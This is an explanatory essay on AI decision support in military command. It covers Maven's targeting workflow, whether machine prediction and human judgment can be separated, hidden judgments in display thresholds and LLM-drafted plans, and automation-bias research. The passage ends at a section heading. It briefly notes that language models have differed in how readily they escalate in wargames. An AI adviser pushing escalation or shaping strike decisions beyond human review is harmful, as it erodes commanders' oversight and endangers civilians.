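# Why the line between AI analysis and human judgment blurs in military command

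## Machine prediction and human decision in a command post

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find targets, plan strikes and manage supplies. They usually promise that machines will analyse data and humans will decide. The US military, for instance, maintains that commanders always make the final call when they use the Maven Smart System, its main platform for AI-assisted targeting (GZERO Media, 2026). The strategist James Johnson (2022) argued in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that the line between the two roles would probably blur because of psychology, organisations and rivalry between states. This division is meant to apply in the command post, where a commander and staff turn information into orders.

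### Commander, staff and software

A commander has the authority to direct forces and answers for what they do. This authority and the arrangements for exercising it are called command and control. On the commander's staff, intelligence officers work out what the enemy has and where, operations officers turn the commander's aim into orders, and others handle supplies, communications and legal advice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps the staff follows for a strike: find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to the lawful ones, rank those by priority, assign each to a unit that can fire, and fire. Soldiers call such a sequence a kill chain. The term is fairly recent, but *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) traces the idea to the 1760s, when French artillery reformers began to replace gunners' experienced judgment with ballistic tables and standard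 procedures.

Analysts used to spend much of their time gathering data from several systems that did not connect with one another, and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and 97 per cent on getting the data together. His figures are a recollection, not a measurement, but *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a shortage of analysts' time. In Iraq and Afghanistan, cameras outnumbered the analysts who could watch them, and some drones recorded round the clock with nobody watching. A decision-support system is meant to relieve that shortage. It is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations which a human can accept or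 reject.

### One target through Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over the project and turned it into a platform that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map.

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher stands at the edge of a town. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals supply the data. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Before any person acts, computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures to recognise launchers scan the imagery and draw a yellow box round the truck on the user's screen.

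In the first human step, an analyst looks at the object in the box and confirms or rejects the label. The Kentucky National Guard, which placed five artillery soldiers with Maven at an air operations centre in Qatar, says that the software speeds up the analyst's job without replacing it, and that positive identification of the target is at the forefront of the process.

The next step is nomination, in which a user selects the confirmed detection and adds it to the proposed targets. Officers then ask whether they may lawfully strike it and how urgent it is. Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers, summarises and drafts in ordinary language. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them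 by strategic importance. An officer may therefore see the launcher ranked third or three hundredth without anyone having chosen that rank.

An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the truck. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. This is another human act, though choosing from a ranked list is a narrower task than working out the options without one.

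The official promise depends on the approval step, and public accounts of that step differ. In Probasco's description of the Army's version, a strike request goes to the chain of command for permission. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user who has selected the aircraft can order the strike from the same screen. Both accounts may well be accurate, since the level of command that can authorize fire varies by unit and Maven adapts its display to the user's role. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target.

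After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensors, and analysts assess the damage. The system can also review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare, and the sequence starts again.

The best-known measure of how much labor this saves predates 2026. Probasco studied the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and interviewed its members and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This result measures manpower in exercises where units fired at practice targets. It does not show how often 20 people would catch a wrong label in a war. Army leaders hoped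 to go further and have firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared that load equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Language models have since raised the pace from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to Manson's figures as reported by GZERO Media. These figures measure how many targets the system can process and give little indication of how many anyone examined carefully.

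Use of Maven has spread quickly. The Pentagon official James Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to the journalist Jon Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The US campaign against Iran began between those dates. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare, now uses the system, Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands on its list, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that by late November the Coast Guard wanted the system too. Maven also holds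 troop records and supply data, and many of its users never work on targets, so the count shows how widely a shared picture of operations has spread, not how many people order strikes.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

In this sequence, Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack, however much the system affects what that person sees. States have not agreed on a definition of "autonomous weapon", but the term usually means a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

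A similar distinction applies to the person's role. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" monitors a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. If the human does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or lack of time, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that is only monitored will. Some warships carry guns of the monitored kind because an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to react.

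Maven's users say that it keeps a human in the loop, but the term sets no minimum for time or attention. An officer who clicks "approve" after two seconds is in the loop just as much as one who spends an hour on the file, so the term does not establish how much human judgment went into a decision.

### Prediction and judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb offer more exact terms for the division of labour. Prediction, in their sense, means using the data one has to produce information one lacks. It can be about the present as well as the future, as in "This vehicle is probably a missile launcher." Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, by setting the aims, values and acceptable risks that turn a prediction into a choice.

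A little arithmetic shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a launcher, *V* the value that the commander places on destroying a launcher, and *C* the cost that the commander attaches to destroying a civilian truck by mistake. Count leaving the truck alone as zero. The expected value of a strike is then *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only when

*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

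A commander who considers a mistaken strike nine times as bad as a successful one is good needs a probability of success above 0.90 to strike. One who considers it ninety-nine times as bad needs a probability above 0.99. A computer-vision model's output of 0.95 for the same image would therefore support a strike by the first commander but count against one by the second. The prediction can't determine whether to strike until someone decides how to weigh a mistake against a success.

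No commander works from such a formula, and the law forbids some attacks whatever the result. Setting the value of not attacking at zero is also a judgment, since a launcher left alone may fire. Still, the example shows what people mean when they say that machines should predict and humans should judge. The yellow box around the truck is a prediction, while deciding that 0.95 is good enough is a judgment. A ranking of targets by "strategic importance" is harder to classify, and some scholars doubt that prediction and judgment can be separated at all.

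### Boyd's loop

Johnson also describes decisions using the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, pictured combat as this cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the popular version, the side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. That interpretation supports automating as much of the loop as possible.

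Johnson thinks this reading leaves out the most important stage, orientation, in which people make sense of what they have observed. Boyd held that orientation depends on "genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, and unfolding circumstances". Two officers might see the same column of trucks leaving a city and interpret it differently. An officer who has watched this enemy retreat before might see a withdrawal, while one who remembers a feint might see the start of a flanking attack. They will give different orders and send the next drone to different places. For Boyd, orientation therefore governs the other stages, including what people observe, and the results of action feed back into it. A staff with a mistaken orientation will make its mistakes sooner if it goes through the loop quickly.

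Critics say the loop is too simple, of little use outside air combat, or impossible to prove false. Johnson grants much of this and treats the loop as an analogy for how commanders think, which seems sensible. It is still useful for identifying which parts of the work the machine does. Maven clearly helps with observation, but a platform that merges sources, labels objects and ranks targets also does some of the orienting. Johnson cites a US Defense Department report on joint command and control that proposes using AI to "sense and integrate" information, which he equates with observing and orienting.

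He objects that algorithms learn from past data and are detached from the political, ethical and cultural setting of a war, so they work worst when events are new or examples are few, as in a nuclear crisis. He wrote this before Maven used language models, and his more absolute statements about what machines cannot do are now dated, but his claim about the blurred line does not depend on them. More capable software could blur the line further, because it gives a busy staff better reasons to rely on it.

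### The four groups of factors

Johnson accepts that armed forces could try to draw a boundary between the machine's analysis, which he glosses as "prediction", and the human's decision, which he glosses as "judgment". Recruitment, simulations, wargames and training might all help to maintain it. He expects the boundary to blur nonetheless into what he calls a human-machine decision-making continuum. If he is right, a rule that confines AI to low-level tactical decisions will not contain its effects, since tactical decisions have strategic consequences. He names the causes in a single sentence, in four groups:

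- **Cognitive:** automation bias (relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants), cognitive offloading (handing part of a mental task to an external aid) and anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to a machine).
- **Organisational:** the politicisation of intelligence, which means bending analysis towards what leaders or organisations want to hear; bureaucratic inertia; and unstable civil-military relations.
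- **Geopolitical:** first-mover pressures, which come from the belief that whoever adopts a technology or acts first will gain a lasting advantage; and the dynamics of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind.
- **Divergent attitudes**, among allies as well as adversaries, to military ethics, risk, deterrence, escalation and "misaligned algorithms".

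The last item, software whose goals do not match those of its users, looks more like a separate cause than something on which attitudes diverge, and Johnson does not explain why he included it in this group.

He supports the list with theory, drawing on Boyd, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz and the study of complex systems. He cites earlier experiments on automation bias, but he does not measure any of the factors himself or estimate how much each contributes. In a summary of the article that CSIS published, he calls for theory-driven hypotheses to guide the analysis of empirical data on how AI affects command.

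## Whether prediction and judgment can be separated

Johnson's claim that the line between prediction and judgment will blur assumes that such a line exists. The best-known case for drawing one in military affairs is an economic argument from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022). *Prediction and Judgment* argues that AI makes people more important in war because it makes prediction plentiful while the other ingredients of a decision stay scarce. Avi Goldfarb is one of the three economists who defined the two terms, and Jon Lindsay studies information technology in war.

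### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

The argument starts from machine learning's strength at prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), a forerunner of the later article, treats nearly every impressive result in AI as prediction, including image recognition, translation and route planning. Better algorithms and more data keep lowering the price of prediction.

When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. Similarly, when prediction gets cheaper, people want more data and judgment, since a model needs data to make predictions, and its predictions are useless until somebody decides why they matter.

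War is short of both complements to AI prediction, good data and clear judgment. Enemies hide, lie and tamper with data, and wars are too rare to supply many examples. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay treats the outbreak of a war as evidence of bad information, because two sides that agreed on the balance of power and interests would have struck a deal instead of fighting. Clear judgment is scarce because allies, political factions and parts of the same army disagree about what a war is for and whom they may legitimately attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever enemy to change the problem once software gets good at solving it.

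They conclude that armies which adopt AI will depend more on people. Someone has to determine which data to collect, which predictions to ask for and what to do with the answers. This doesn't hold equally for every task, and Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by the supply of data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
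| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The shortage of data has eased for some tasks (an army can photograph missile launchers by the thousand) but much less for questions about what an enemy intends. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) still finds that adequate data for avoiding surprise are often unavailable. He expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting but thinks that "it cannot be relied on for judgment".

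The conclusion that people matter more is also less reassuring than it sounds, because human judgment can become more valuable without becoming more available. If an army wants many more decisions from the same few officers, their judgment becomes more valuable because demand for it has outgrown the supply.

The answer also depends heavily on what "judgment" means. In a seminar covered by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*, Goldfarb defined it as anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data. By that definition, machines can never take over judgment, because anything they learn to do will count as prediction. The military papers define judgment more narrowly, as setting payoffs, so the claim that machines can't take it over could turn out to be wrong.

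### Johnson's stronger claim

Johnson, who cites Goldfarb and Lindsay, also concludes that people will matter more. But Goldfarb and Lindsay treat prediction and judgment as parts of a decision that can be divided between a machine and a person, while Johnson doubts that AI can reliably complement a commander at all and expects the handoffs between the two to become "incongruous". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* presents a milder version of Johnson's view, in which AI pushes "elements of judgment deeper into the system" without replacing the human decision outright.

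Johnson calls his own reasoning a "slippery slope argument". Such an argument needs a reason why nobody can stop partway down, and his four groups of factors are meant to provide one. But part of the blurring would occur even with an alert officer, an honest staff and no foreign rival, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Who sets the threshold

The launcher formula needs only a small change, which is to count the value of a successful strike as the cost of a missed one. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, *C*₁ the cost of hitting a civilian and *C*₂ the cost of sparing an enemy. Striking is then the lesser evil when

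*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

A cost ratio of 9 to 1 gives a threshold of 0.90, as before, while 3 to 1 gives 0.75.

Suppose a computer-vision system scores 300 vehicles in a day and its scores are accurate, so 95 of every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.95 are hostile.

| Score | Vehicles | Hostile | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

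A map with 300 boxes is hard to read, so an engineer at the company that makes the software sets a display threshold, and the map hides any box that scores below it. At a threshold of 0.90, the officer sees 100 boxes. At 0.75, the officer sees another 100, of which 80 are hostile vehicles and 20 are civilian. Whether those 100 are worth striking depends on how much worse the commander considers hitting a civilian vehicle than sparing a hostile one. If it is three times as bad, striking them all does 60 units of harm and sparing them does 80, so they are worth striking. If it is nine times as bad, striking them does 180 units of harm, so they are not. The engineer who chose 0.75 may have been thinking only about clutter, but that threshold suits only the commander who uses the lower ratio.

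Officers still decide whether to strike the vehicle in each box. If they have other evidence about each one, a low display threshold may be wise, because it lets them consider more vehicles and reject the bad ones. Whether they can undo the engineer's choice of threshold depends on what else is on the screen. Suppose that all 200 boxes look alike and that an officer holds to 9 to 1, which means a threshold of 90 per cent. On average, 87.5 per cent of the vehicles in the boxes are hostile. An officer who knew this and had no other evidence would have to reject all 200, including the 100 that were worth striking. An officer who assumed that a box meant "good enough by our standards" would approve them all and hit 25 civilian vehicles instead of 5. Printing the score beside each box would solve the problem for officers who have time to read it.

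The opposite mismatch is harder to repair, because an officer can only approve or reject boxes that appear. If the engineer picks 0.90 and the commander holds to 3 to 1, the 80 hostile vehicles in the second group are never shown. Thresholds have similar consequences when the scores concern people, as in the reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that rated residents of Gaza as suspected militants.

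### Labels, data, ranking and omission

The threshold is the easiest of these hidden judgments to see because it is a single number. Others enter before the model produces any score, when people label the pictures that teach it what "hostile" looks like. "Missile launcher" is a fairly factual label, but "hostile vehicle" requires the labeller to decide whether it covers a pickup that carries food to fighters, or one whose driver has a rifle in a country where most drivers do.

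Deciding what to measure raises the same difficulty, and armies faced it long before machine learning. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara judged progress in Vietnam by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated the figure to please their superiors, and Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure, because the number of dead had little to do with the Viet Cong's determination to go on.

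Training data can change the balance between errors even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose half the vehicles in the training set were hostile and the model gives a certain kind of image a score of 0.90. Such images are then nine times as common among hostile vehicles as among civilian ones. If the model is used in a town where only one vehicle in ten is hostile, civilian vehicles outnumber hostile ones by nine to one. The two ratios cancel, so a vehicle that scores 0.90 there has only a 0.50 probability of being hostile. An officer who still strikes at 0.90 is acting as if killing a civilian were no worse than sparing an enemy. This is a mistake in prediction, because engineers can correct the scores if they know what share of the town's vehicles are hostile. But the officer can't tell from the screen whether anyone has done so.

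Ranking matters more as the number of options grows. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human staffs worked on the same battle-management problems. In the second experiment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem from each vendor, an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to review one vendor's solutions to a single problem, so in practice the officer will look at the top few. To rank a plan that saves fuel above one that lowers the risk to a pilot, the software has to weigh fuel against that risk. Either someone chose the weighting, or it emerged from training without anyone choosing it.

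In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that social media algorithms "have more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history" (reviewed in Leszkiewicz 2021, *This year's Reith Lectures ask*). Johnson applies the remark to command, where software shapes what decision-makers see without showing what it has left out or rejected.

The comparison is only partly fair. Russell was describing algorithms that learned to change their users' preferences because predictable users click more, and a targeting system has no such incentive unless its makers reward it for recommendations that officers accept. But his point about selection also applies to targeting, for example to the 80 vehicles that never reached the screen.

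Staff officers have always filtered reports, ranked options and kept bad ideas from reaching the general, and each of those acts mixed prediction with judgment. AI therefore did not end a clean division between the two. But a general can ask a staff officer why an option is missing, and Lindsay points out that commanders routinely press subordinates to explain and justify their decisions and expect evidence for an assessment. The engineer who set the display threshold is not there to be asked, and the same threshold may apply to every screen in the theatre.

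### Language models that draft courses of action

Older decision-support systems mostly supported prediction rather than judgment. They date from the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) places their main contribution in Boyd's observing and orienting phases, where they turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture. A language model, by contrast, can draft a course of action, which is a plan for accomplishing a mission. Staffs usually prepare several, and the commander picks one or sends them back for changes.

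A commander might ask such a model for plans to carry out an order to take a bridge by dawn and keep civilian harm low. One draft might send helicopters in at night and accept that some of the crews may die. Another might shell the far bank first, which protects the crews but endangers the people who live there. A third might wait for a neighbouring unit and miss the deadline by two hours. Each draft settles a trade-off that the order left open. The commander still chooses, but from trade-offs that result from the training text, the developer's adjustments and the wording of the request, and the drafts may not include a plan that leaves the bridge alone.

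Lindsay counts generative AI as prediction because it works by statistical prediction. This describes the mechanism correctly, since a language model produces each word by estimating which words are likely to follow, but the finished text can also contain judgments. If the model has learned from thousands of plans how planners tend to weigh risks to crews against risks to civilians, it is predicting judgments, and an officer who signs the result has adopted one. Such models cross the line between prediction and judgment by design, because drafting a plan requires setting priorities.

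Armed forces already use tools of this sort. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, supplies US Pacific Command and US European Command with AI planning agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an unnamed research organisation and appears in an item about an eBook from Scale AI, the company that built the system. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on another agent-based tool, for targeting.

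General-purpose models have spread further. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's language-model platform, has 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. A military version of ChatGPT was added to the platform on 31 August (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). It is for controlled unclassified information, so staff can't use it for secret war plans but can use it for much of their ordinary writing. NATO announced in August that its own version of Maven was fully operational. Headquarters had used it in exercises to improve their decision cycle, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

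In the second DASH experiment, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan. However, a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment, with Canadian and British operators, the tools took less than a minute and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Some of these tools may not have been language models, and the setting was a simulation in which organisers inserted the weather by hand.

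Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Johnson's unqualified claim that AI cannot effectively complement a commander. It also casts some doubt on the table above, which assigns planning to people and machines together because the judgments are difficult. However, the test measured whether a plan could be carried out, and a workable plan may destroy a target that wasn't worth sending a bomber to hit. One American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, praised some of the outputs as "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such drafts surely save time, but completing one is different work from asking whether it is the right plan, and the draft already settles much of what the final plan will be.

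Wording also makes prediction and judgment harder to separate, because people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. Psychologists have repeated this result many times, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies it to military advice from AI. "Saves 40 of 50 soldiers" and "loses 10 of 50" are the same prediction. Every sentence a language model writes involves some framing, whereas a yellow box leaves little room for it. The choice of model may matter as well, since language models have differed in how readily they escalate in wargames. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* therefore asks that the operator have enough time, and enough awareness of the system's limits, to compare the drafts critically, which is difficult for an officer who is using the tool because time is short.

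### Judgment made in advance

Defenders of the division can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the engineer's threshold was also a human judgment, made earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this from the start, writing that where people can define precisely when to take an action, one act of judgment can apply to many situations. Rules of engagement already work this way, and people don't generally think that a soldier who follows them has handed the decision over to the rules.

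*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) describes how software might separate prediction from judgment. It divides a choice into four steps: list the alternatives, define the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. Machines would do most of the first three, with occasional human input, and people alone would do the fourth. A commander might assign 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss would then score 1,000 points, the same as sinking two carriers and losing two fighters. A commander who strongly prefers one of these outcomes has entered the wrong numbers and should change them. Once the numbers are right, the system can apply the commander's values at machine speed.

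This works well for the vehicle example. The commander states a ratio of nine to one, and the software derives the 0.90 threshold from it and displays the ratio on the screen. The judgment is then as human as before, and it belongs to someone with the authority to make it. But the reply doesn't hold for the engineer's 0.75, because nobody with authority chose that threshold, and a judgment made in advance has to be made knowingly.

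The ratio also has to fit the case. A ratio of nine to one might suit a truck with one driver. For a bus carrying twenty people, each of whom counts as much as the driver did, the ratio becomes 180 to 1 and the threshold rises above 0.994. A programmer can add rules for buses, ambulances, and trucks on market day, but Johnson notes that specifying all the possible contingencies would take too long, which is why someone has to interpret the output when it arrives. The carrier points have a similar weakness, because a commander with two fighters left would hardly value each at the same 500 points as a commander with two hundred.

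Some considerations may never make it into a rule. In the "naked soldier", an old case in the ethics of war, an enemy soldier is bathing in a river, unarmed and unaware. The soldier is a lawful target, but some people who have had such a person in their sights have declined to shoot. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) mentions the case and argues that a targeting system can be right about who may be attacked while missing what bears on whether they should be. One could write a rule for bathing soldiers, but it is doubtful that one could write a rule for a case no one has foreseen.

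The first two of the four steps also contain more judgment than DeWees and colleagues allow. In their example, a pilot is hunting a missile system, and they list four possible results, depending on whether the missile is destroyed and whether the pilot survives. They mention the lives of bystanders when they discuss values, but no result on the list includes a dead bystander. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows that a value in step four has no effect unless somebody thought of the corresponding result in step two, which is one of the steps they would give mainly to machines.

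The more completely a commander can state values beforehand, the less anyone has to decide when the target appears. DeWees and colleagues accept that subordinates, and potentially even autonomous machines, could then act in the commander's absence. That may be a defensible way to fight, but it is inconsistent with armies' promise that a commander always makes the final call.

### A line without a sharp edge

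The other reply is that a distinction can be useful even if its boundary is vague. Estimating whether a truck is a launcher is plainly different from deciding how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify, even if many cases fall between them. Without the distinction, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the engineer's threshold.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the vagueness of the boundary does not prove there is no boundary. Officers can still use the distinction to inspect any label, cut-off, ranking or draft plan, by asking which trade-offs it reflects and who agreed to them. But a headquarters cannot be staffed by assigning prediction to software and judgment to officers, because the software already contains judgments.

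Goldfarb and Lindsay called it an open question, for any given AI, "who makes the motivating judgments and when". On that reading, their argument is compatible with Johnson's, because human judgment can matter more than ever while less of it belongs to the person who approves the strike. An officer who sees the scores, knows the cost ratio and asks for the missing options could still exercise most of the judgment, as officially promised. Johnson's stronger claim then amounts to a prediction that busy officers won't do this.

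## Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion

Busy officers can fall short of the official promise in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the first of Johnson's cognitive factors, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The other, which Johnson does not list, is what psychologists call algorithm aversion, or rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. An officer prone to automation bias might approve a strike on a bread van that the system has mislabeled as a launcher, while one prone to aversion might dismiss a correct label and leave a real launcher free to fire.

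### Bias, aversion and justified trust

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996 as a mental shortcut that uses a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". People who take the shortcut stop looking for other evidence once they have the machine's answer, even if they know it can be wrong.

The shortcut produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates omission with a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel, died. An analyst makes an error of omission by never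 examining a stretch of road because no yellow box appears there, and an error of commission by approving a box around a bread van.

When the system does give advice, there are four possible results:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct use | Error of commission |
| **The person rejects it** | Possible algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

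Following wrong advice does not by itself show bias. Suppose a classifier labels 95 vehicles in 100 correctly and an officer working alone manages 80. If the officer can't tell which labels are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all, which results in five mistakes instead of twenty. The officer should aim for calibrated reliance, which means following a system's advice to the degree that its reliability in the case at hand justifies. The same classifier may deserve trust in open desert but very little in a town full of similar trucks. And an officer who can plainly see that a vehicle is a school bus should reject any other label, however good the classifier's record is.

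To show that someone has automation bias or algorithm aversion, a researcher has to know how good the advice was and what else the person could see. Both faults can exist in one army, or in one officer who trusts a classifier too much at night and too little by day.

Governments have worried more about automation bias than about algorithm aversion. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, suggest two reasons for this emphasis. AI errors often look plausible, so users may not notice them, and people tend to blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. For example, an officer who kills a family on a machine's advice is likely to be blamed more than one who ignores a correct warning and loses a barracks, even if the same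 number of people die.

### Why reliable systems get less checking

People check a system less as it improves, so automation bias may not fade even though their trust is more often justified. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

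People probably check reliable systems less because checking takes effort and is useful only when it finds a mistake. An operator who checks 100 outputs from a system that errs once in ten will find about ten mistakes. If the system errs once in a thousand, the operator will probably find none and reasonably conclude that the effort was wasted. Shortly before the fatal crash of 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot while busy with emails and calls. He praised it in an email: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

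A team can make more errors with a more accurate machine if its operators check the machine's work less carefully. Suppose a machine labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. Its operators know it is unreliable, so they check carefully and catch 60 of the errors. The remaining 40 give the team an error rate of 4 per cent. A new machine gets only 50 wrong, but the operators have relaxed and catch just 5 of them. That leaves 45 errors, a rate of 4.5 per cent.

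In general, if the machine errs at rate *e* and people catch a share *c* of its errors, the team's error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*).

Halving *e* helps only if *c* does not fall too far. In this example, the operators must still catch more than 20 per cent of the new machine's errors. If they catch less, the team does worse than it did with the old machine, even though the new one makes fewer errors. The operators also correct five errors per thousand vehicles, down from 60, although a human is in the loop in both cases.

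The example assumes that people never overrule correct advice. This assumption favours the old machine, because operators who check hard and expect errors will sometimes see errors that aren't there. If they wrongly overrule a share *f* of the correct labels, the team's error rate becomes

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The old machine produced 900 correct labels. If its suspicious operators wrongly reject just six of them, a small amount of aversion, their total rises to 46 errors. The team with the new machine and the lazy operators then makes fewer errors again, provided those operators reject no correct labels. So an army that measures only how often its people catch the machine's mistakes may train them to be suspicious and end up with more mistakes overall.

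### A survey in nine countries

Most early experiments on automation bias used small American samples, and few dealt with military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their first answer or switch. In the other test rounds they got no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers described the adviser as either having "undergone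 extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it, and randomized whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

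The curve alone can't support all of that. It counts every switch after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it doesn't distinguish mistaken reliance from justified reliance. The switching rate was 20 per cent among the least informed people and 16 per cent among the best informed, but these figures don't show that the first group was averse to AI and the second well calibrated. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

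A separate result supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than changing a right answer to a wrong one, rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Accepting randomly chosen advice without thinking would give roughly 50 per cent, so respondents with more AI background seem to have been more selective.

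Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. Respondents who got every practice round wrong later switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The perfect scorers were also more influenced by whether the AI had finished its testing. They switched in about 20 per cent of cases when it had and 16 per cent when it hadn't, while people with poor scores switched at about the same rate either way.

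### West Point cadets and civilians

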